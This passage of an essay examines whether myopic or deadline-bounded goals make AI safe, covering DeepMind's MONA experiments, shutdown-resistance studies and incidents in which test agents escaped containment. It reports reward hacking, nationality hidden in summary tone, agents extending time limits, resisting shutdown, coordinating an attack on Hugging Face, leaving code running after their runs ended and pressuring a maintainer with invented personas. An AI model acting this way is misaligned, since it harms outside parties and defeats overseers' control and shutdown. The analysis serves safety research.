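*Open Problems with Myopia* uses a similar test in which a system can press a button to gain 1 unit of reward in the current episode but loses 10 in the next. Over 100 episodes, a system that always presses gains 100 units and loses 990, for a total of −890, while one that never presses ends with 0. A system that optimizes for total reward therefore leaves the button alone, whereas a myopic system should press it every time.

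Developers want the system to press the button here, because a system that leaves it alone is giving up something now for a larger gain later, and so is a system that hides its real goal during training. A system that never makes that kind of trade seems to have no reason to deceive anyone.

However, a system that doesn't value later episodes might still not press the button. Suppose it believes its predecessor in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, which gives it 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained, which gives it 0. Refraining looks better, even though the system can't change what its predecessor did. Philosophers call this reasoning superrationality. A system that counts only what its action causes would press, because pressing adds 1 unit whatever its predecessor did.

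Uncertainty about the present can have the same effect. In another version, pressing the button takes 10 units from every system that runs after step 1,000. If a system doesn't know which step it is at and thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past step 1,000, it expects to lose more than the 1 unit it would gain, so it refrains for its own sake. Similarly, a system that can't tell whether it is still in training or already in use might deceive its developers because it may be about to benefit.

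The post also describes a case with two buttons. The first ends the environment and gives the system 1 unit. The second takes 1 unit from the system and gives 10 to the system in the previous episode. A myopic system should press the first. But if it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether to let it exist, it has a reason to press the second. BoMAI would ignore a faint suspicion of this kind because it plans with only its most probable model of the world, but a commenter noted that it would act on a strong one.

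Even a system with none of these doubts could fail the test if its goal were "don't press the button", which is perfectly myopic. Any sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

One proposed remedy is to make the system decide in a deliberately "dumb" way. It would ignore any resemblance between its own choices and those of its copies, never doubt where or when it is, and never build a successor that reasons differently. Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes, meets several of these conditions. But a system that follows it would sometimes gain by rewriting itself to cooperate with its copies. One commenter thought that giving a system such specific beliefs about its own situation might be about as hard as giving it good goals.

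Another commenter was more hopeful, because policy-gradient training rewards a system for pressing the button, provided that it meets similar situations during training. Krueger and colleagues' results with simple agents support this. The commenter still worried that a system might adopt long-term values after a long chain of reasoning. This worry, like most of the others, applies only to a system that can reason about its copies and its own training. Developers could watch a narrow chess program pass the test for years and still learn little about a general assistant.

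### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The benefits of many useful actions come late, so a system rewarded only for immediate results may never learn to take them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, offers a way round this called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be later, and the system immediately receives a reward based on that judgement.

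Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages the action at step t according to

r(t) + γ × r(t + 1) + γ² × r(t + 2) + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

r(t) + approval(t)

The overseer must give this approval without seeing the action's results. Suppose a system can tamper with a sensor by moving it now, for no immediate reward, and collect 10 units of reward at the next step. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the tampering with those 10 units. Under MONA, the overseer sees no use in moving the sensor and gives it 0 units of approval, so the system never learns to do it. If the overseer values a sensible preparatory step at 3 units, the system receives those 3 units immediately.

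MONA targets reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want) that takes at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. In a post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah ask whether developers can prevent bad behaviour that they know will happen but won't be able to recognise. MONA only requires the overseer to see no reason for a tampering step, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as tampering.

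Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained to maximise this reward has no incentive to control states or rewards after the current step, whereas ordinary training gives a system an incentive to control all of them. A system trained on this reward still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of the current step.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards in each. Two of the environments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two-step episodes. In every experiment, a fixed copy of the language model or a calculation gave approval in place of a human overseer.

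In the programming environment, the model wrote ten tests for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. The fixed model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code earned up to 1 unit for passing the model's own tests, minus a small penalty for length. The team told the model that it was a "bad programmer" because otherwise it would have been too good at these problems for training to improve it.

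After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was obviously cheating. When it had to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. Later it returned a fixed value. The MONA learner used Python's sorting function. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The pattern held on average over ten runs of each method.

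The loan environment tested whether a model would hide its reasoning. It summarised a loan application and then decided whether to grant the loan, using only its summary. Another model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With 1 unit for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, the best average score without using nationality was

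0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The ordinary learner exceeded this score while almost never triggering a penalty, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, an applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The summary praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the application described her as Welsh, but warned that she had very little disposable income when it described her as English. The MONA learner scored about 0.4. Switching the nationality in the applications greatly reduced the ordinary learner's score and left the MONA learner's unchanged.

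The penalty mattered little. In one run, the team accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary learner still hid nationality in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that penalties cause models to hide their reasoning.

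Camera Dropbox is a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 unit for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can earn more by using a box to block the camera and then pushing both boxes in. For this game, the team calculated the approval from a policy that plays as the designers intended.

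In the version with a neural network, the agent given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and played as intended in 7.7 per cent. The agent trained with MONA blocked the camera in 0 per cent of cases and played as intended in 99.9 per cent. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

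The team also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When blocking took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons. A deadline has the same weakness, since it protects only against plans that take longer than the time allowed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that developers won't know how long the shortest hack is and will have to guess cautiously.

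A fourth environment gave no clear result, and the team left it out of the main comparison. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each agent valued the item more in half of them. The team expected agents under ordinary training to notice this and let whichever valued the item more win it for as little as a penny. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including coded opening bids, but ended up bidding to their limits, just as they did under MONA. Agents under ordinary training therefore don't always learn a hack that needs several steps, even when one is available.

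### The price of approval

MONA should almost always earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, which optimises that reward directly. This is an advantage when the measured reward is wrong. When it is right, MONA can miss excellent strategies that no overseer would have approved. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have discouraged it.

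MONA need not lose much performance. If the approval comes from an accurate estimate of how well an expert would do from each position, MONA does at least as well as the expert, and if the overseer has perfect foresight, MONA finds the best possible policy. But few overseers have such foresight outside a small grid. In Camera Dropbox, noise in the approval made the agent less reliable, and without approval it needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

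Showing the overseer what happens after each step can bring the hacks back, though it is an obvious way to improve the overseer's judgement. In the loan environment, the team had an unchanging copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as approval for the summary. The learner soon learned to steer the copy's decision with a gloomy or cheerful tone. To avoid this, approval has to depend on whether a step looks good in advance, not on whether it worked.

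Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of overseers between these extremes. The most cautious approves only steps that would help it finish the job itself. A less cautious one, which they recommend in most cases, predicts how useful a step will be if the AI continues the job. The overseer could also consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, but the traders might notice the hidden nationality, realise that it would lead to a high score and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed. If the overseer instead waited for the real outcome and rewarded that, the method would be ordinary reinforcement learning.

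MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. It could also flatter the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* discusses a harder case, in which a system proposes to write a novel full of propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer can't judge the novel properly without reading it, but reading it may persuade them to approve. Developers can make each step small enough to check, but even a small step by a very capable system might be dangerous.

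The researchers offer no guarantee against multi-step hacks either. An action the agent takes for its immediate reward may happen to set up a hack, which the agent can then exploit in one more step. The researchers consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also warn that a model may pursue hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training, even if MONA gives it no incentive. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems then available, whose hacks people could still detect and correct.

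That warning about character matters for anyone hoping to use MONA to produce a system with short-term goals. Carlsmith points out that if a person could predict perfectly how many coins an action would eventually bring, rewarding the prediction would adjust a network exactly as rewarding the coins would. Real predictions are imperfect, but he thinks rewarding them could still be a way to produce long-term goals through short episodes. MONA's approval is such a prediction, so it may teach a system to value the long-term results the overseer has in mind, and that system could have reasons to resist being switched off. MONA limits how a system learns to plan without determining how far into the future its goals reach.

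### Replacing the perfect overseer

The original overseer in Camera Dropbox already had the correct strategy. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with one that learned from examples, using two simple classifiers trained on recorded games. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to intended play, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second, so a move with estimates of 0.7 and 0.2 earned 0.5.

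| Overseer | Agent blocks the camera and scores twice | Agent plays as intended |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Heath took the first two rows from data that DeepMind had released, so they confirm what the original team reported but don't show that an independent run would give the same result. He did rebuild the simpler version of the game, which uses no neural network.

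The zero in the last row is less encouraging than it looks, because the agent failed to play as intended in about 88 per cent of cases. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole has little chance to cheat, as Heath acknowledges. His agents trained for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most settings only once. With longer training, they might have learned to play properly or to block the camera. Still, the result shows how much of MONA's success in this game could depend on an overseer that is never wrong.

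Both studies count hacks within an episode. Neither let its agents give up reward in one episode for more in the next, so the results don't show whether an agent's goal ends when the episode does. Adding a button for this trade to Camera Dropbox would be easy, but its agents are too simple to reason about their copies or about whether they are still in training. A more informative experiment would offer the button to a language model trained with MONA, in some episodes that look like training and others that look like real use.

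## What have real AI agents done when given one task in a confined setting?

Language-model agents work on real computers, whereas the agents in Camera Dropbox push boxes around a grid of sixteen squares. Developers often give language-model agents one job, a time limit and a restricted machine, much as Omohundro did with his chess player, and some of these agents have worked against their limits.

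An early case is the AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2024. The system uses language models to think up experiments, run them and write papers about the results. Each experiment had a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the system tried to raise the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, its program kept relaunching itself until a person had to step in. Sakana AI reported that the system sometimes made such unexpected changes to increase its chance of success.

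Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* quotes a mundane explanation for this from Jimmy Koppel, who had studied the system closely. The system's coding tool shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is that the program ran out of time, allowing more time is an obvious fix. In the example that Sakana published, the limit also seems to have been in the experiment code, which the model was supposed to edit. The case is therefore weak evidence of any drive to keep running, although many readers took it as an AI breaking free of its time limit. It also shows that a time limit offers little protection if the system can edit the limit and has no reason to leave it alone.

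### Shutdown before the job is done

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested a more explicit limit. They gave each model a series of maths problems, and it had to run a command to get each new one. The instructions warned that the model's machine might shut down and told the model to allow this, even if it hadn't finished. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

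Thorstad reports that the three most capable of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, the 2026 version of the study, covers more than 100,000 trials. Resistance depended on the strength, clarity and position of the instruction to allow shutdown. Models were less likely to obey it in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, and it is inconvenient for developers, who normally put their most important rules in the system prompt.

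Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The company's researchers examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and found that the model treated the maths problems as its main goal. When they added an instruction that allowing shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting. Palisade also tried firmer wordings, which reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted.

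DeepMind's explanation is convincing for Gemini, but it doesn't show that a single-task system is safe, because an unfinished task is itself a reason to keep running. A bounded-duration system has the same reason until its deadline. The experiment didn't test behavior after a deadline, when shutdown should no longer interfere with such a system's goal.

Thorstad adds that the task couldn't have caused significant harm, so the results don't show that models would resist a clear request made for serious reasons. He also reads most of the results for the other models as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is fair, although the three models that resisted most were also the most capable.

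### A sealed test with a shared door

In July 2026, a far larger group of agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are a technical report by OpenAI and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

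Each agent had one narrow task from a test called ExploitGym. It had to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Its instructions said it would fail if it used any other approach. The agents worked in separate containers, and OpenAI meant to keep them off the open internet and out of contact with one another. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It launched tens of thousands of agents, and many ran for several days.

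The containers were not fully sealed, because the agents shared an internal store of software packages. Some discovered they could leave one another messages there. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also reached the internet through the store, and on 10 July one found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public. About 700 agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

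Agents in training had already left messages in the store in May, and others gained administrator access to it in late June. A security alert on 27 June led OpenAI staff to the test, but on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July, the agents' traffic caused the store to fail. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

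The confinement that a leading company used in practice failed here, but it was much weaker than the designs theorists describe. BoMAI's computer would have no outside connection, whereas these containers shared a service that could fetch files from the internet. The agents found a flaw in that service that OpenAI hadn't known about.

### An answer they didn't trust

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI reports that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

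(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool that check. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answer they already had.

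METR concludes that the attack grew out of this effort. The agents hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face's systems. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
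| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the second motive and describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, as Fortune (2026) did in July. METR's account better explains why agents that were sure their task was impossible joined in. But the motives overlap, since records of other attempts might also reveal how the scorer worked.

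The agents were in a similar position to Shulman's chess machine, which has played its game but can't be sure that the game counts. Each agent could pass its task only once, so it had a natural maximum, but it kept working because it didn't trust the answer it had. Unlike the chess machine, which acts on a tiny doubt, these agents had a firm and mistaken belief. Telling them how the scorer worked might have prevented the attack, but it would also have shown them how to cheat.

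Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their assignment and carried on anyway. One decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

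### Work that outlasted the agents

Each agent's run ended when its limited budget ran out. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. Some agents near the end of their budgets left programs to report on the scorer after they had stopped. In METR's paraphrase, one reasoned that it wouldn't see the results after it exited, but that leaving the program would be altruistic. An agent that places no value on anything after its run has no reason to help others continue.

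Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs or ruin their chances of passing. One agreed to stop early with most of its budget left, after reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". These agents gave up their own runs to help a group that was attacking another company, so willingness to stop is not enough to show that a system is safe.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels to help one another during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. The agents may therefore have been following a learned habit of cooperation, without any settled goal about the future. Either way, they worked for results that would come only after their runs had ended.

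Stopping the agents from outside was more effective. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, and by then all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack were gone. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. The attack then faded, partly because it had produced nothing useful about the scorer. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

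However, switching off the first group of agents had not removed the tools they had made and left in the store. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the store.

### The agents that stayed out

OpenAI hasn't published the exact number of agents it launched. If it was 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6 per cent of the total, and the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent. Most agents therefore had no known part in the attack, mainly because few of them used the board. METR looked at 533 agents that were active on the board as the attack got under way, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in.

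OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, the software and system prompt it normally uses for customers cut the tendency to compromise outside systems more than 100-fold. Like DeepMind's result, this suggests that clear instructions matter a great deal. But with so many agents, even a small remaining tendency can lead to damage. A 100-fold reduction would still have left seven of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

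Training had also rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such attempts to probe the surroundings became more common during one of the training runs behind the internal model. Limiting reward to a single task did not discourage the cheating, because it earned the reward within that task.

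METR's findings have limits. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. They found several errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided free computing credits and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation covered only events up to 13 July and didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour.

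In a Planned Obsolescence post giving a personal view, one of the investigators called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI is right that the incident had an unusual combination of causes, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because impossible tasks get into large tests by accident and developers deliberately train models to be persistent.

### Tests with the internet switched on

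Other developers and testers soon reported similar cases. AISI's *Incident Report* notes that Anthropic was one of them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes how, on 4 August, two testing organisations reported more incidents with Anthropic and OpenAI models.

The most useful account comes from AISI, the British institute, because it gives the number of runs. Seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the real internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in total.

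| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. According to Scientific American, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

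None of the agents broke out of its sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a sealed machine can contain an agent. It is better evidence about whether a narrow task limits what an agent does, because the agents had one challenge to solve on a simulated network and some of them targeted real people to solve it.

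The set-up explains part of this. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with safety training needed to be told. But in some runs, the agent went beyond its assignment even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

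The agents may also have thought that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. That matters for judging whether the agent meant to deceive anyone, but the maintainer would have received the same code and messages either way.

AISI found nothing out of bounds in 112 of the 122 runs (92 per cent). The incidents were concentrated in one model, with a rate of 21 per cent for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so capable agents don't all behave this way. The other five models had no incidents in 44 runs combined, which is stronger evidence against a high rate than against a low one. If their true rate were 7 per cent, they would have a result like this about 4 per cent of the time.

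The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. Some of the ten runs might have been clean if it had left nothing.

By the end of July, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The Hugging Face attack was therefore not unique, but the count can't show how common such incidents are without the number of runs that went well.

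### Testing a deadline directly

None of these agents had a bounded-duration utility function. Their budgets were limits on the machine, and their developers had no way to write an end date into what the agents valued. The incidents are evidence that a narrow task and an ordinary sandbox are not enough to make a system safe, but they don't show what a system would do if it placed no value on anything after a deadline.

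Such a system might have joined the attack too. The agents were trying to pass a test before their runs ended, and many had days left. About 30 hours after the Hugging Face credentials were discovered, an agent first ran its own code on the company's servers. A goal that ended after one day would have given a single agent little reason to start, but a one-year goal like the chess machine's would have left plenty of time.

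A direct test would have to vary only the deadline in the goal. Researchers could simulate a network and an outside company, then train two groups of agents on the same tasks. One group's score would stop growing at a stated hour, while the other's would continue to grow. Every agent would then have a chance to break into the company, which would set back the agent's current work but bring a benefit either before or after the stated hour. If the training had produced the intended goals, the first group would ignore the break-in whenever the benefit came too late, while the second group would often go ahead.

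The researchers could test how the same agents respond to an off switch at different times. A bounded-duration agent may resist shutdown an hour before its deadline, but should be indifferent to it an hour afterwards. The researchers could also let agents leave a program running after they stop, to see whether they still work for results beyond the deadline. To separate the effect of the deadline from the effects of frustration and doubt, the researchers should make some tasks impossible and tell only half of the agents exactly how the scorer works.

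The experiment would need about 200 agents in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the break-in rate from 20 to 10 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent would take about 1,500 in each group. Each agent would also need its own copy of the network, because agents that can leave one another messages don't count as independent runs.

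## How much useful work can a limited system do?

Even if an experiment showed that a deadline in the goal keeps agents out of other people's computers, developers would adopt deadlines only if the agents could still do valuable work. In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that people could build a system like BoMAI, his own design, but that it would be inconvenient for some uses because a machine in a sealed room can't deal with the economy at high speed.

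### Orders and services

Yudkowsky contrasts an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own with a task-based AI, which carries out a series of human orders, each of limited scope. A task-based AI can ask its users what they meant, before or during the job, and it needs only as much power as the job requires. Its builders have to explain what would count as a safe cure for cancer, for example, but not everything that people value. Yudkowsky still expects such an AI to be extremely hard to build, and its users would be constantly tempted to misuse it.

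He also wants it to be strong enough for a "pivotal act", such as preventing everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. A job can therefore be limited in scope and still demand enormous ability. It is also hard to give a system only the abilities it needs. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that a general system has no separate modules for thinking about cars and thinking about planes, so designers can't give it different levels of ability in the two.

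In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects a large collection of AI services, each doing one kind of job, such as translation, instead of a single general agent. In a talk at EA Global (2018), he described services as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". The collection becomes general because one of its services develops new ones. A company that needs a system to design pumps would order one from that service and wouldn't need a machine that can do everything. Drexler thinks this process could eventually automate all human tasks, including AI research, which he breaks down into fairly narrow technical jobs.

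A system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. A translation service works better if it has extensive knowledge of the world, but its task is only to translate the text it is given. Drexler claims that general agents would offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. He acknowledges that services could help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to stop collections of services from behaving like agents.

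In 2023, Drexler thought his model still fitted the facts quite well, although he had not expected anything like language models. It fits less well now that companies train general models to work on one job for days.

### The AI chief executive

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI systems with short-term goals would supply most of AI's power. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result, such as a piece of software or a bridge design, on its own merits. Maximising a company's value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can confidently assess a strategy for it until the company has tried it.

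They accept that someone may build an AI with long-term goals, but doubt that it would beat people who have good short-term AI. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The AI chief executive would have to be much better at strategy than the human one for the first firm to dominate, and they give several reasons to doubt that it would be.

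The main reason is that the world is hard to predict. A sophisticated weather model predicts tomorrow's weather much better than a simple rule does, but has little advantage for a day several months away. They think the same is true of business and politics, so extra intelligence would bring diminishing returns in long-term planning. They also cite Swedish army test scores. If fast information processing were the key to running a company, they would expect chief executives to score in the top 0.1 per cent, but the executives don't.

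Training is another obstacle. Suppose a system receives a reward only at the end of a 100-step plan, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 0.6 per cent of attempts reach the end, so the system rarely receives a reward to learn from.

Readers of the essay objected that companies also choose their leaders for charisma, experience and luck, which lowers the leaders' average test score even if intelligence helps at every level. They also objected that the Swedish data can't show what an intelligence far above the human range would achieve. Barak and Edelman themselves mention a further reason for doubt, from chess. Teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone, but now that programs have improved, the human partner probably adds nothing.

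Another reader objected that a dangerous AI wouldn't need a clever long-term strategy, because it could use its short-term skills to break into computer networks and copy itself. Barak and Edelman answered that defenders would also have short-term AI and could use it to produce far more software with proven security, though this depends on the defenders acting first.

*YC-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models run a simulated company. Trust between the company and its clients changes over time, some clients are hostile, and growth brings financial pressure. Only 3 of 12 leading models finished with more capital than they started with. Failing to spot hostile clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies, and the best predictor of success was how much a model used its notes.

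This supports Barak and Edelman's view that AI is weaker at strategy than at engineering, at least for the models available in early 2026. It doesn't support their explanation. The models often worked out the right strategy and then failed to follow it, which better training might correct. If unpredictability were the cause, they would have failed even if they had followed their strategies perfectly.

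### A billion dollars, one step at a time

A short-term system might also help with strategy. In a part of *Scheming AIs* posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith imagines that you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but don't know how. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next steps as circumstances change. The AI cares only about whether you reward the step it has just proposed, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward.

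If you can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to propose steps that lead towards the billion. You can then pursue your own long-term goal using ideas from the AI that you couldn't have had. Once you have rewarded a step, the AI has no further interest in whether the company succeeds, so the company's future gives it no reason to resist being switched off.

Some AI safety researchers would object that superhuman planning towards a distant goal must be dangerous, whatever its source. Carlsmith answers that the AI plans for the future only in ways that earn your approval now. If you can tell which plans are lawful and ethical, it gains nothing by proposing others. If it can fool you, he expects it to propose plans that look good but don't work, which is better than plans for a takeover. But a plan that only looks lawful could still seriously harm other people.

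He accepts four worries about the argument:

- Some important tasks may be too hard for people to check, let alone do.
- Developers may not be able to produce a system that has only short-term goals.
- Someone could easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner.
- Systems trained directly on long-term goals may simply perform better.

He still considers the short-term system quite a bit safer than one with a long-term goal. He thinks it could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs, running short experiments and testing security. These jobs suit it because people can examine the results soon afterwards.

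Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, just as undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover. But the billion-dollar business plan is harder to check than a proof, and small errors accumulate. Suppose one proposed step in 100 is harmful and you catch 90 per cent of the harmful ones. You then miss one harmful step in every 1,000 proposed, and over 300 steps the chance of missing at least one is about 26 per cent.

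Someone also has to look ahead, because judging each step only by its immediate result can lead to a much worse outcome. Suppose one contract pays 5 million dollars and leads nowhere, while another pays 1 million and opens up a market worth 100 million. Someone who counts only the immediate payment takes the first and ends up 96 million worse off. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) proves that there is no limit to how bad this kind of choice can be. It also finds that looking just one step ahead avoids some of these mistakes. In Carlsmith's example, the human supervisor has to look ahead, and will sometimes reject a brilliant step for the same reason that MONA's overseer would.

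### When short tasks add up to a long plan

A simple program could also replace the supervisor by asking the AI for the next step, carrying it out, reporting the result and asking again. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that their own proposal, Scientist AI, could be used this way. They intend it to have no goals and only to estimate how likely different answers to a question are. But a user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have other software carry out the answers.

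The combined system would then pursue the goal for as long as the program ran, even though each answer was a separate short job. If an agent with that goal would disable the off switch, an accurate answer would include disabling it. Carlsmith correctly notes that many powerful things can be dangerous when given the wrong command, and that this doesn't make them all as dangerous as a system with its own long-term goals. But the wrong command is a real possibility here, because language-model agents already work this way. Software feeds each result back to the model and prompts it for the next step.

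A chain can also form between systems that each have a deadline. In one online discussion, a writer proposed an AI that makes as much money as it can in a day and then shuts itself off. A reader replied that the owner would run a new copy the next day, and that each copy could profit from trades its predecessor had set up. Suppose an ordinary copy earns 100 dollars a day. Another version spends 10 dollars a day on preparations that bring the next day's copy 30 dollars. Over 100 days, the ordinary version earns 10,000 dollars and the other earns

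90 + 99 × 120 = 11,970

Another reader pointed out that a copy that cares only about its own day has no reason to spend the 10 dollars. But an owner who compares the two versions over 100 days will keep the one that prepares for its successors. So by choosing the more profitable version, the owner can end up with a long-term planner, even though every copy switches itself off on time.

### The pull towards longer tasks

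METR estimates each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. Most of the tasks are in software.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
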